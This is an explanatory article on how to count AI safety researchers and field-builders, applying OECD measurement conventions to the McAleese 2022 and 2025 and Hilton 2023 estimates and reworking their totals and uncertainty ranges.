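# Counting AI safety researchers and AI safety field-builders

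## Who counts as a safety researcher and who as a field-builder

AI safety is work that aims to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence, meaning the risk of a global disaster or the end of humanity. Technical researchers try to make AI systems safe, for example through alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) or evaluations (testing what a model can and will do). Governance researchers study the policies, laws and institutions that might reduce the risk. Other people in the field do little or no research and instead recruit newcomers, train them, or supply the money, offices and contacts that researchers need. They are usually called field-builders.

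No official body counts AI safety researchers or field-builders, the people who work to recruit and support them. Several people have made rough counts of researchers, and the usual total for 2025 is about 1,100, though that includes advocates and officials. No full public count of field-builders seems to exist.

People count AI safety workers for several reasons. The oldest is to judge how neglected the problem is, since an extra person usually matters more when few people already work on it. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, made an estimate for this purpose for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He spent about two days on it and saw little point in spending more, because his revision had raised the total by a third and the field still looked highly neglected. A reader replied that this left open whether the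 right number was 500 or 500,000, which is fair, since a headcount alone can't establish how many people would be enough. Newspapers also use such numbers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

A second use of these counts is to decide where one more person would help most, which depends more on the split between the two groups than on the total. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, argues that an hour of field-building may enable many hours of research, yet most people with suitable skills go into research or policy. The guide cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only around 300 fellows for other kinds of work. All three organisations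 do field-building and have openings to fill, so they are well informed about the shortage but also have a stake in it. Some critics worry instead that recruiters mainly produce more recruiters. The two sides can't make much progress on this disagreement until they agree on who belongs in which group.

### Heads, hours, stocks and flows

Statisticians had the same difficulty with research in general. In June 1963 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets many statistical standards, met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how to survey research and development (R&D). The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the seventh edition of the resulting handbook, has a chapter on which people to count. The OECD wrote it for national surveys, in which statisticians can question employers directly. Someone who counts AI safety researchers from staff pages can't do this,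 but the definitions still apply well.

The simplest unit is the head: one person who does the work, for however many hours. The alternative is the full-time equivalent, or FTE, which the OECD defines as a ratio:

FTE = hours actually spent on R&D in a period ÷ hours conventionally worked in that period

The period is usually a calendar year. Suppose ten people each lead discussion groups in an AI safety course for four hours a week, all year round, and a normal working week is forty hours. The headcount is ten, the number of people taking part, but the amount of work they do is 10 × 4/40 = 1 FTE.

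The OECD adds two conventions. No one can count as more than one FTE in a year, however long their hours. People who contribute less than 0.1 FTE, about twenty working days a year, should normally stay out of both totals, because including many very small contributions would make the workforce look much bigger than it is. The ten discussion leaders are exactly at the 0.1 FTE threshold. If their course ran for eight weeks instead of a year, each would put in 32 hours, less than 2% of a full-time year, and a statistical office would drop all ten. This cutoff is sensible for a national survey of laboratories, but it would exclude more of the work in field-building, where volunteers and part-timers do much of it.

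Someone with posts at two institutes appears on two staff pages, so adding up headcounts across organisations counts jobs rather than people. This is a practical problem because AI safety is a small field whose members often hold several positions at once, such as a university researcher who mentors for a fellowship. Counting in FTEs solves it in principle, provided the counter notices that the two entries are the same person.

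The other distinction is between a stock, the number of people who hold a role at one time, and a flow, the number who enter or leave it over a period. A fellowship with 50 places and two six-month cohorts a year has a stock of 50 fellows on any day and a flow of 100 a year. Adding the 100 to a count of researchers taken on one day would count the programme at twice its size. The OECD describes three ways to report a headcount: on a fixed date, as an average over the year, or as everybody who took part at any point in the year. It prefers the fixed date and warns that the whole-year total is prone to double counting.

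Figures for field-building include both stocks and flows, often in the same paragraph. According to an 80,000 Hours guide, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has a team of seven (a stock) and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021 (a flow added up over several years). Nearly 1,000 of those people now have full-time AI safety roles, which is another stock. The same guide puts the number of people working full-time to reduce AI risk at just over 1,000 in 2025. Together, the last two figures would make BlueDot's former students almost the entire field, which is hard to believe because many members arrived before 2021 or by other routes. "AI safety role" probably has a wider meaning in one figure than in the other, and the dates also differ somewhat.

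### Four rules and six cases

Choosing between headcount and FTEs determines how much of a person to count, but not whether to count them as a safety researcher or a field-builder. There are four rules for deciding that, and people who make these counts usually mix them.

The method that takes the least work is to classify people by employer. The counter lists AI safety organisations, labels each one as a research or field-building body, and gives everyone on its staff page the same label. The OECD does something similar when it assigns an institution's research to the sector of the economy the institution belongs to. It calls this the institutional approach, and pairs it with a functional approach that divides an institution's resources according to what they are used for. In AI safety, a count by employer depends heavily on which organisations are listed. It leaves out anyone who works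 elsewhere, including academics who study safety problems in ordinary computer science departments, and it counts a listed research institute's accountant as a researcher.

Counting by job title avoids the accountant problem. Titles are public on staff pages and LinkedIn, and some, such as "research scientist" and "policy analyst", are fairly clear. "Fellow" is ambiguous, because it often means a salaried researcher at a think tank but means a trainee in a training programme. The OECD advises survey-takers not to rely on titles alone, because a person employed as a researcher may do a technician's tasks on a particular project, and a technician may do a researcher's. It gives the same advice about degrees and seniority.

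A third rule splits each person between the two categories by share of working time, which the counter finds out or guesses. This comes closest to measuring what the field can do. It also takes the most work, since few people in the field keep time sheets and an outsider can learn little about their hours from a website.

The last rule classifies work by what it produces. Work that produces findings, methods or papers is research, and work that produces trained researchers, funded projects or new members of the field is field-building. This rule best fits the ordinary meaning of the two terms, but its drawback is that one hour of work can produce both kinds of result.

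Six kinds of job bring out the differences.

| Case | By employer | By job title | By share of working time | By what the work produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research manager at a fellowship | Field-builder | Researcher | Split between projects and coaching | Mostly field-builder |
| Fellow in training | Missed, or lumped in with the fellowship's staff | Researcher | Researcher for the project hours only | Researcher, if the project yields something new |
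| Professor who supervises students | Missed, unless the list includes university groups | Unclear: "professor" does not reveal the topic | Split between research, supervision and teaching | Both |
| Grantmaker | Field-builder, unless the foundation is on the research list | Field-builder | Field-builder | Field-builder |
| Operations manager at a research institute | Researcher | Support staff | Support staff | Support staff |
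| Policy advocate | Researcher at a think tank, advocate at a campaign group | Advocate | Split, if the advocate also writes reports | Neither: the product is a change in law or opinion |

**The research manager** helps fellows plan their projects and keeps them on track. 80,000 Hours gives managing technical researchers as an example of field-building, but the OECD counts as researchers those who plan and manage the scientific side of other people's research. Both views are reasonable, because a manager may contribute to research by talking a fellow out of a badly designed experiment, and may also advise the fellow on where to apply for work. A count by hours could record this split, but no one has the data.

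**Fellows** resemble doctoral students. The OECD counts doctoral students who do research as researchers but excludes their coursework from R&D. It counts master's students only if they are paid for research, or if the research part of their studies is substantial and separable from the rest. By analogy, a fellow who spends three months on a mentor's project would count as 0.25 FTE researchers for the year, and a participant in a reading course would not count as a researcher. Hilton is stricter and excludes people who are still building skills for a later role, even if they already think of themselves as on the way to working on AI risk. A fellow who learns to do research by writing a publishable paper could be counted or excluded under his rule.

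**Professors** can do research and train researchers in the same hour of supervision. The OECD's guidance counts supervision as research when it amounts to directing a specific project with enough novelty, but not when the supervisor only teaches methods or corrects theses. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students, although one with no interest in mentoring will not develop much talent. An hour of supervision can reasonably be counted as either research or field-building, but counting it as both would count the professor as more than one person.

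**The grantmaker** is the easiest of the six to classify. The OECD says that raising, managing and distributing research grants is not R&D, and 80,000 Hours includes grantmaking in field-building. Only the employer rule causes difficulty, because a foundation that also publishes analysis can be listed as a research organisation, and its grantmakers then count as researchers.

**The operations manager** handles an institute's contracts, payroll, hiring and office lease. The OECD separates direct from indirect support. It counts an accountant who works only for one research team as R&D personnel, under "other supporting staff", but includes accountants in a large firm's central accounts department only in the costs. Neither kind of accountant counts as a researcher. Hilton also separates support staff, whose roles he calls complementary, from the people who work directly on the problem.

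**A policy advocate** may count as a direct worker, a field-builder or neither, depending on which reasonable definition one uses. The OECD excludes policy advice, media relations and close support for legislation from R&D, but includes research that gives decision-makers a thorough knowledge of a question. Hilton counts advocacy as direct work on AI risk, alongside governance research. 80,000 Hours classes podcasts and videos that explain the risks to a wide audience as field-building, because they are often a person's first contact with the subject. Its guide adds that ordinary policy work can have the same effect, and gives the example of SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill that probably introduced many policymakers to the central questions of AI governance.

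### The definitions in use

Most disagreement about the size of the field comes from a few such decisions, each applied to every organisation on a list.

In the broadest usage, a "researcher" is anyone who works on AI safety, whether as a scientist, an engineer or an analyst. Counts that follow this usage divide the total into technical and non-technical research. Non-technical research includes governance, policy and "meta-level" work, which is work about the field itself, such as estimating the number of safety researchers. This usage leaves almost no one without a category, but it also counts some field-building as research. That has little effect on the overall total but greatly distorts any comparison between researchers and field-builders.

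Hilton instead tries to measure how much working time goes directly into reducing existential risk from AI. He counts researchers, engineers and other staff who seem to work directly on technical safety or on strategy and governance, as well as advocates. He leaves out people in training and engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but have a different main purpose. He also leaves out work that affects the risk only indirectly, including much of AI ethics, efforts to prevent war between great powers, and efforts to build effective altruism, the movement for doing good by evidence and calculation from which many people in AI safety came. Hilton says that these are judgement calls and that the line between direct workers and the rest is uncertain.

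His definition is narrower than the loose one in some places and wider in others. It excludes people who study the field, or makes them borderline cases at best, but includes lobbyists, who are hardly researchers in any ordinary sense. Similar totals under the two definitions could therefore describe rather different sets of people.

His estimate of complementary roles also can't be used as a count of field-builders, despite the name. He took organisations with enough data on their researchers, compared the number of researchers with the total number of staff, and applied that ratio to the field. The result mostly counts support staff at research organisations and leaves out people such as a student who runs a campus group.

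For field-building the fullest published description is the one from 80,000 Hours, and it is broad. It covers:

- fellowships and courses
- career guidance
- events
- university groups
- shared offices
- research management
- public communication
- grantmaking

These all develop talent or build infrastructure for other people's work. The category's boundaries are not sharp. The guide lists *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, as an example of public communication, but it could equally be called forecasting research that found a large audience.

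Some organisations are counted as both research and field-building organisations. The guide's examples of field-building include MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with research mentors; the shared offices Constellation and LISA; and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. All four also appear as technical research organisations in the 2025 tally of about 1,100. Either placement can be defended, since these organisations host research but exist largely to help other people do it. But anyone who takes the number of researchers from the tally and the number of field-builders from a list like 80,000 Hours' will count the same staff on both sides of the ratio.

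People who write about hiring in AI safety often also distinguish field-building from operations. Operations staff do work that any organisation needs, such as managing contracts, coordinating recruitment and running payroll. Field-building in this narrower sense involves decisions about the field as a whole, such as which kinds of researcher it will need in two years or which projects a donor should support. These writers acknowledge that the two overlap a great deal, since many field-building jobs consist of operational work and both suit generalists. 80,000 Hours hardly separates them. Its guide gives the think tank IAPS as one example of the shortage of field-builders. IAPS's policy fellowship drew thousands of applications in one round, but the job of helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified candidates. The guide describes this as trouble finding operations staff.

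The overlap matters less if operations staff are classified by whom they serve. A payroll manager at a research institute supports researchers, but works for a single employer, much as a payroll manager at a bank does. Someone who books rooms and housing for a fellowship does similar tasks for people who will go on to work all over the field. It seems reasonable to call the payroll manager support staff and the fellowship organizer a field-builder.

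### Categories

The categories below are based on what a person spends most of their working time producing, or on their employer if a staff page gives no other information. Groups that only some definitions include have their own rows, so readers can move them from one side of the ratio to the other without recounting.

| Category | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Technical researcher | People who do research or engineering to make AI systems safe, including professors who supervise students on such projects |
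| Governance researcher | People who study policy, law, institutions or strategy for AI risk |
| Advocates, officials and communicators | People who press for changes in law or opinion, work on AI risk in government, or explain it to the public |
| Trainee | Fellows and others still learning to do the work |
| Support staff | Operations, finance and administrative staff of research organisations |
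| Field-builder: programme staff | Paid employees who run fellowships, courses, events, shared offices or career services, including research managers and operations staff at these programmes |
| Field-builder: grantmaker | People who choose and manage grants for AI safety work |
| Field-builder: organiser | People who run a local or university AI safety group, usually part-time and often as students |
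| Field-builder: facilitator | People who lead discussion groups in an AI safety course, usually for a few hours a week |

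## How researcher counts are made: the estimates of 2022 and 2023

The best-documented counts of AI safety researchers date from September 2022 and January 2023. They are too old to show how big the field is now, but they are explained in enough detail for a reader to check them. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) goes through the field one organisation at a time. Hilton averaged three estimates, including McAleese's, and both arrived at about 400 people. The current total of about 1,100 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), an updated version of the 2022 post.

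### Counting by organisation

McAleese wanted to measure research capacity, so he counted in full-time equivalents. He used "researcher" in its broadest sense and made separate tables for technical and non-technical work.

He began with a list of companies, non-profits and university groups, some listed under the name of the professor who ran them. He then estimated how many people at each one worked full-time on safety, using four kinds of evidence. He trusted web pages that list an organisation's researchers most, followed by information from people who worked there, then publications, and finally LinkedIn's staff figures. For the publications, he wrote scripts to collect posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, and papers from DeepMind and OpenAI, and then counted the different authors. DeepMind tags its safety papers, but he had to classify OpenAI's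 by hand.

All four can overstate the number of safety researchers, especially at large organisations. A team page may list affiliates who work on something else, and an author count treats a full-time researcher and an engineer who helped with one paper equally. McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 20 technical researchers, but later wrote in comments under his post that its alignment team had probably had only five to ten members before it grew to about 20 in 2023. The two figures may not cover quite the same people, but they give some idea of how far off a single row can be.

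For each organisation he gave a best estimate, a lower and upper bound meant to enclose the truth with 95% confidence, and a rating of how good his information was. These are the largest of the 22 technical rows:

| Row | Estimate | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 | Medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 25 | 5–50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | Medium |
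| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | Low |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | High |
| Remaining 16 rows together | 105 | 54–188 | High or medium |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 | Medium |

McAleese's non-technical table has 13 rows and adds up to 86 people, with a range of 41 to 203. Five rows of ten people each make up more than half of the total. They include OpenAI and DeepMind, where he gave a range of 1 to 20 each, with low confidence. He thought the non-technical total was less accurate than the technical one because non-technical work is harder to define and he had spent less time on the estimate.

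The two tables list 277 and 86 people, for a total of 363. He rounded these figures to 300 and 100, which gave an estimate of 400. He expected the true number to be higher because he had probably missed some organisations. Still, the rounding added 37 people, more than any named organisation in his tables has.

### The row called "Other"

Almost three in ten of the technical researchers are in the "Other" row, which covers people who don't belong to a listed organisation, such as independent researchers, trainees on fellowships and doctoral students in departments that mostly study other things. McAleese looked for them among people who had posted on the Alignment Forum.

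McAleese's early version counted the forum's authors as a separate group. A reader, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that most of them worked at organisations listed elsewhere in the table. Kwa checked who had written the year's top posts, found people from the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Conjecture and DeepMind, and concluded that four or five of them appeared twice. McAleese then looked up every author from the previous six months or so, removed those he had already counted, and arrived at about 80.

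That fixed most of the double counting, but the count still depends on whether trainees are included. The 80 include participants in two training programmes, MATS and Refine, as well as master's and doctoral students. Kwa thought MATS alone had about 31 fellows that summer. Hilton leaves trainees out, so the same row could be much smaller under his definition. The estimate would also miss a safety researcher who published only at academic conferences and worked at none of the listed organisations, because they would be in neither the forum data nor the table.

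### The range for the total

McAleese calculated a range for the whole field by adding up the lower bounds of all the rows and then the upper bounds. The bounds of the technical rows sum to exactly 99 and 558. He didn't call the result a 95% interval, but readers could easily take it for one because each row gives a 95% interval.

It would be one only if the rows were all wrong in the same direction at the same time. The lower total of 99 describes a world in which DeepMind has 5 safety researchers instead of 20, Anthropic has 5 instead of 15, and every other row is also at its minimum. If the errors are independent, some rows will be too high and others too low, and much of the error will cancel. The usual approximation in that case is to square each row's distance from its estimate to its bound, add the squares and take the square root:

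- Downwards, the distances combine to about 74, so the lower bound is 277 − 74 = 203.
- Upwards, they combine to about 97, so the upper bound is 277 + 97 = 374.

The range shrinks from 99–558 to about 203–374. Most of the uncertainty comes from "Other", which accounts for 78% of the summed squares on the lower side and 52% on the upper side. Time spent refining that row would therefore improve the total more than the same time spent on the small institutes.

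The narrower range is too narrow, however, because some of the errors are shared. If McAleese defined safety work too broadly, he probably overcounted at every company on the list. The range also doesn't account for organisations missing from his list. A fair 95% interval for his technical total probably lies between the two ranges, and its upper end is harder to determine than its lower end.

### What readers changed

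McAleese published the table row by row, so readers could correct it. One commenter, Mauricio, thought the non-technical count, then 93, should be about 55. He argued that several of the organisations studied many subjects besides AI and that others did hardly any research. He noted that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had no research section on its website and seemed to focus on policy and field-building.

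He also objected to BERI and SERI, two organisations that mainly support other people's work. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps university research groups with administration, and MATS grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). McAleese had listed five researchers at BERI and ten at SERI. When McAleese checked, neither seemed to have any full-time researchers, so he deleted both.

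He accepted more of this criticism than one would guess from the final figure of 86. He deleted BERI and SERI, moved ten people at the company GoodAI to the technical table, and cut his figures for four other institutes, which together took 40 people out of the non-technical total. After readers pointed out omissions, he added eight people at Rethink Priorities, five at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, ten more at OpenAI and DeepMind, and ten in a new "Other" row, 33 in all. The total fell by only seven, although he had removed more than 40% of the original entries. Because a headcount can stay nearly the same while the people in it change a great deal, a stable total isn't much evidence that the definition behind it is sound.

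Removing BERI and SERI was correct for a count of researchers, but McAleese had no separate table for support or field-building staff, so the people at those two organizations were not counted at all. He kept Open Philanthropy in the table of researchers, however, so field-builders can't be counted just by adding up the organizations his table leaves out.

### Averaging three estimates

Hilton estimated the size of the field in three ways and combined the answers. Each time, he applied his definition of direct work and counted FTEs.

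AI Watch is a website that the programmer Issa Rice started in October 2017 to track people and organisations in AI safety. Rice wrote that it had no firm criteria for inclusion. He generally looked for people who had published something original on AI safety, and a substantial blog comment could be enough. He also added office managers at safety organisations, but left out funders. If an organisation also worked on other things, he tried to add only the safety staff, but added everybody when he couldn't tell who worked on safety.

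A copy of AI Watch from June 2024, a year and a half after Hilton used it, lists 9,061 positions at 155 organisations. About two thirds of the positions (6,172) have no end date, so the database doesn't show whether those people have left. A headcount based on it could therefore include people who have left, or count someone once for each organisation they are listed under. The database lists 363 people under OpenAI, and some of them, such as Daniela Amodei and Tom Brown, left to start Anthropic and are listed there too. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is listed under ten organisations, and Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, is listed under two.

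The database also had gaps. A reader who consulted it in 2022 reported in the comments on McAleese's post that several well-known researchers were missing, along with whole organisations such as Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center. Hilton therefore judged how many FTEs did direct work at each organisation, rather than simply counting names. He based this on how many staff and researchers the site listed for each one, both in total and for 2022, and arrived at 196 technical and 151 governance workers.

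**The academic share.** For his next estimate Hilton adapted one by Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Leech thought that the usual counts missed a lot of useful work because they covered only people linked to effective altruism, and he tried to work out how much academics in neighbouring fields were contributing. He started from the number of academic computer scientists who work on AI, which he put at between 84,000 and 103,000, and multiplied it by the share of their work that might help with long-term safety:

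SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here SR is the safety-relevant share, C is the share of AI work meant to make systems more capable, and S is the share meant to improve short-term safety, such as by making today's systems reliable. CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that is also relevant to long-term safety.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is 90%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. Then SR = (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0095, a little under 1%. Multiplying Leech's population by this share gives about 800 to 980 full-time researchers. SL multiplies both terms, so lowering it from 10% to 5% halves the result. No survey has measured SL, and people who know the field well disagree about its value.

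Leech said he had low confidence in the particular estimates and warned readers not to trust the model's averages. He also assumed that academic work of this kind was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem. One reader thought even that was too small a discount, because alignment probably needs people who are deliberately trying to solve it. Another pointed to animal welfare, which remains a neglected cause even though universities employ many people who study animals. These objections concern how much the work is worth, so a discount for effectiveness makes sense in a model of impact but not in a headcount.

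Hilton divided the organisations in Leech's estimate into technical and governance groups, adjusted the academic share to fit his own definition, and made a similar allowance for academics outside computer science. He estimated 580 technical and 100 governance workers.

Hilton made what he described as minor changes to McAleese's classification of organisations and got 267 technical and 81 governance workers. Removing the Center on Long-Term Risk, a five-person research group, from McAleese's non-technical table gives exactly Hilton's governance figure and its bounds. Hilton reported the bounds as a 90% interval, so he treated the sums of McAleese's row bounds as the uncertainty of the total.

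| Source | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance FTE (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean | about 312 | about 107 |

Hilton combined the three estimates for each group by taking their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. This gives ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312 for technical workers and ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107 for governance. The sum is about 419, which he reported as around 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the total are technical workers.

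An ordinary average would have given 348 and 111, or 458 in all. The geometric mean is lower because it gives less weight to one unusually high number, here Leech's 580. It suits quantities that people tend to get wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. Someone guessing the size of an unfamiliar field is about as likely to guess half the true figure as double it. Hilton made the same assumption about his intervals when he treated the distributions as approximately lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve.

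### Why the academic estimate is so high

The technical estimate adapted from Leech is about three times the one from AI Watch and more than twice the one from McAleese. Most of the difference comes from where the calculation starts. A count based on a list of organisations starts at zero and grows only when the counter finds another group that says it works on AI safety. Leech's model starts with all academic AI researchers and removes those whose work isn't relevant. Because it starts with at least 84,000 people, each additional 1% that the modeller considers relevant adds at least 840 researchers, more than twice as many as McAleese found in the field.

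The two methods also count different people. A computer scientist who studies how to make image classifiers robust, and has never thought about existential risk, may contribute to Leech's total through the overlap terms, but McAleese would leave that person out. They differ because Leech was asking how much useful work gets done, and McAleese was asking how many people do it on purpose. Even the number of people who do it on purpose depends heavily on the source. Leech collected several overlapping lists and found 37 Alignment Forum authors who, as far as he knew, worked full-time, about 110 researchers in a review of papers from 2019, and 778 names in AI Watch, many of them inactive or working on other risks.

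The order is different for governance, where AI Watch gives the highest figure. Leech's model of academia covered only technical work, so Hilton had to supply the rest himself. Rice may also have raised the AI Watch number by counting an organization's whole staff when he couldn't identify the safety specialists, since many governance researchers work at institutes that study several global risks.

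### Three estimates, but not three independent ones

Averaging works best when the estimates have independent errors, but Hilton's three estimates have much in common. They all cover the same well-known organisations, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Leech consulted AI Watch. Hilton also decided who counted as a direct worker in all three, so if his definition of direct work was too narrow, every figure in the table is too low.

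If the errors in Hilton's three technical estimates were fully independent, they would partly cancel, and combining his intervals would give a 90% interval of about 155 to 535, whose upper end is 3.4 times the lower. If the estimates always erred together, nothing would cancel, and the interval would be about 100 to 820, a factor of 8. Hilton's published interval for the whole field spans a factor of 5, which is between the two and seems reasonable for estimates that overlap this much.

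The same caution applies to the wider agreement on a figure of 300 or 400, because much of it comes from shared data rather than independent counts. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, told McAleese that he had also settled on 300 technical researchers, though he thought the number was more likely to be too high than too low. His published estimate cited AI Watch among its sources. An earlier 80,000 Hours figure of 300 for the whole field also came from AI Watch, and McAleese compared his own total with it. Hilton then used both AI Watch and McAleese.

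### What each method misses

An organisation list misses people in places the counter hasn't thought of. In December 2022 a reader asked McAleese about research groups at Charles University in Prague and Carnegie Mellon University, and in February McAleese added them, with five people in total. Nobody knows how many similar groups are still missing, but those that publish in languages other than English are probably the most likely to be. An organisation list is still the best choice for a current headcount, because anyone can dispute a single row without rebuilding the rest. It works equally well for organisations that run fellowships or courses, provided the counter puts them in a separate table.

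A database of people has the opposite problem, because it collects names faster than it removes them. Rice also found that most organisations don't list interns and that job start and end dates are hard to find. With complete dates, AI Watch would be the only one of these sources that could track people between jobs and measure how many enter and leave the field. Without them, it is more useful for checking other lists, for instance to find a researcher who appears under two employers.

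The academic-share method can count people who would be missing from any list of safety organisations, but it doesn't identify them, so nobody can check the count person by person. It is a reasonable way to estimate how much larger the field would be under a looser definition, but a poor basis for comparing researchers with field-builders, because most of the academics it adds came to their subjects through ordinary university careers, with little influence from AI safety fellowships and courses.

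## The 2025 count of researchers and what it leaves out

The usual total of about 1,100 people comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which McAleese published on 27 September 2025. He estimated that about 600 FTE worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical safety. As in 2022, he listed organisations and estimated the safety staff at each one. The new lists are longer but give less indication of how sure he was of each number.

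### How McAleese built the lists

He looked for organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool in which an AI model searches the web and writes a report. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the research fellowship, also shared data on organisations. He included organisations that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) or contributed significantly to it, through research or other work such as governance and advocacy. The technical list covers the risks that people misuse AI and that AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

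The post didn't explain how McAleese estimated the headcounts, so a reader asked in the comments whether they came from Gemini. McAleese replied that he had used Gemini to find organisations, then visited their websites and made the estimates himself. He relied on much the same evidence as in 2022 and chose each number by intuition.

Visiting the websites can reveal whether the AI tool invented an institute or exaggerated its size, but not whether it missed any. A web search probably works best for groups that call themselves AI safety organisations, so the omissions are unlikely to be random.

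McAleese's older list gives some idea of how much such a search can miss. The 2025 technical table has 39 groups founded in 2022 or earlier, but the 2022 table had only 21 named rows, so at least 18 of the 39 were absent from it. Some of their members were probably in the 2022 row for people without a listed organisation, and a few groups may have turned to safety after they were founded. Even so, the 2025 list is unlikely to be complete. One reader thought it lacked dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work and named several. McAleese said he had never come across them and would work on adding them.

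The 2025 tables also give only one number per organisation, without the lower and upper bounds or the confidence ratings given in 2022, so readers cannot calculate a range for the new total from the tables alone.

### The technical total

Readers may come across several versions of the technical figure. McAleese first reported 620 active FTE, but his table had two rows for Apart Research, which runs research sprints and other programmes for newcomers. One row listed 10 FTE and the other 40. After a reader pointed out the duplication, he replaced them with a single row of 30, and the active total became 604.

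The technical table still shows the old total of 645 at the bottom, but its rows now add up to 629 FTE. Of those, 25 belong to three groups that the table marks as closed: the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and a research group at New York University. Excluding them leaves 604, which is the number to use.

Each organisation has one category, and the active rows add up as follows.

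| Main subject | Active FTE | Largest row |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind and Apart Research, 30 each |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic, 40 |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute, 50 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | OpenAI, 15 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | David Krueger's group, 15 |
| AI security | 21 | Palisade Research and Realm Labs, 6 each |
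| Eleven smaller categories | 60 | Redwood Research, 10 |
| Total | 604 | |

The categories are only a rough guide to what individuals do. The count lists all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, for example, though the company also does other kinds of safety research. A few of the listed organisations, such as MATS, are mainly training programmes.

Six organizations account for 210 FTE, just over a third of the total: the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apart Research, the evaluation group METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. A 50% error in the count for one of them would affect the total more than leaving out several small institutes.

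The biggest change from 2022 is probably that the 2025 table drops the "Other" row, which was for people outside the listed organisations. The new table has separate rows for two individuals, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but leaves out anyone else who works alone.

In 2022 there were 80 people in "Other" for every 197 at named organisations. The same ratio in 2025 would add 604 × 80/197 ≈ 245 people and bring the technical total to about 850. That is probably too many, because "Other" included MATS fellows in 2022 and MATS now has its own row. The right addition is still unlikely to be zero, and McAleese told a reader that he might bring the category back.

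### What "non-technical" covers

The figure of 500 covers much more than AI governance researchers, though people sometimes read it as a count of them. The largest row in the non-technical table, with 50 FTE, is the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Pause AI, a protest movement that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, has 20, and the funder Open Philanthropy has 15.

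There is a small mismatch here too. The text of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* now gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE, but the printed table has 45 rows, which add up to 489:

- governance, 223 FTE in 16 organisations
- research, 161 FTE in 17
- advocacy, 79 FTE in 9
- forecasting, 20 FTE in 1
- a group that supports whistleblowers and a watchdog, 6 FTE in total

Counting only the "research" category would undercount governance researchers. McAleese filed the Centre for the Governance of AI under "governance", although it is a research institute and, with 40 FTE, the second-largest entry in the table. A more sensible method is to start with everyone and subtract the staff of organisations whose main product is not research.

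| Step | FTE removed | FTE left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with all 45 rows | | 489 |
| Remove advocacy groups | 79 | 410 |
| Remove the whistleblower group and the watchdog | 6 | 404 |
| Remove the European AI Office and the British and American government institutes | 85 | 319 |
| Remove Open Philanthropy | 15 | 304 |

This leaves about 300 governance researchers. Added to the 604 technical FTE, they make about 900 researchers in all, rather than 1,100.

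Some of these decisions are debatable. Leaving out the officials at the British institute also excludes its policy researchers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is excluded with the advocacy groups even though much of its work is forecasting. The 304 still include seven people at Encode AI, a campaign group founded by students, and 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom may work on company policy or government relations. Counting only the "research" category, without Open Philanthropy, gives 146.

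A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought the table overstated the size of even the research institutes. McAleese had given the centre 25 FTE, but the researcher said it covers a very broad range of topics in AI governance, ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of the most powerful future systems. He was referring to a group that studies AI risk and a programme that tests AI systems and advises policymakers on the results. He expected the table to overstate other institutes with a wide remit too, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which is listed at 15 FTE.

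McAleese replied that he had guessed the fraction of each organisation's staff working on AI safety and that his guesses might be too high. He offered to lower the Leverhulme figure, but the table still lists 25. Counting a quarter of the staff at both institutes would remove another 30 FTE and leave about 274 governance researchers. The table also lists 15 FTE for AI Now, another institute with a wide remit, which might need a similar cut.

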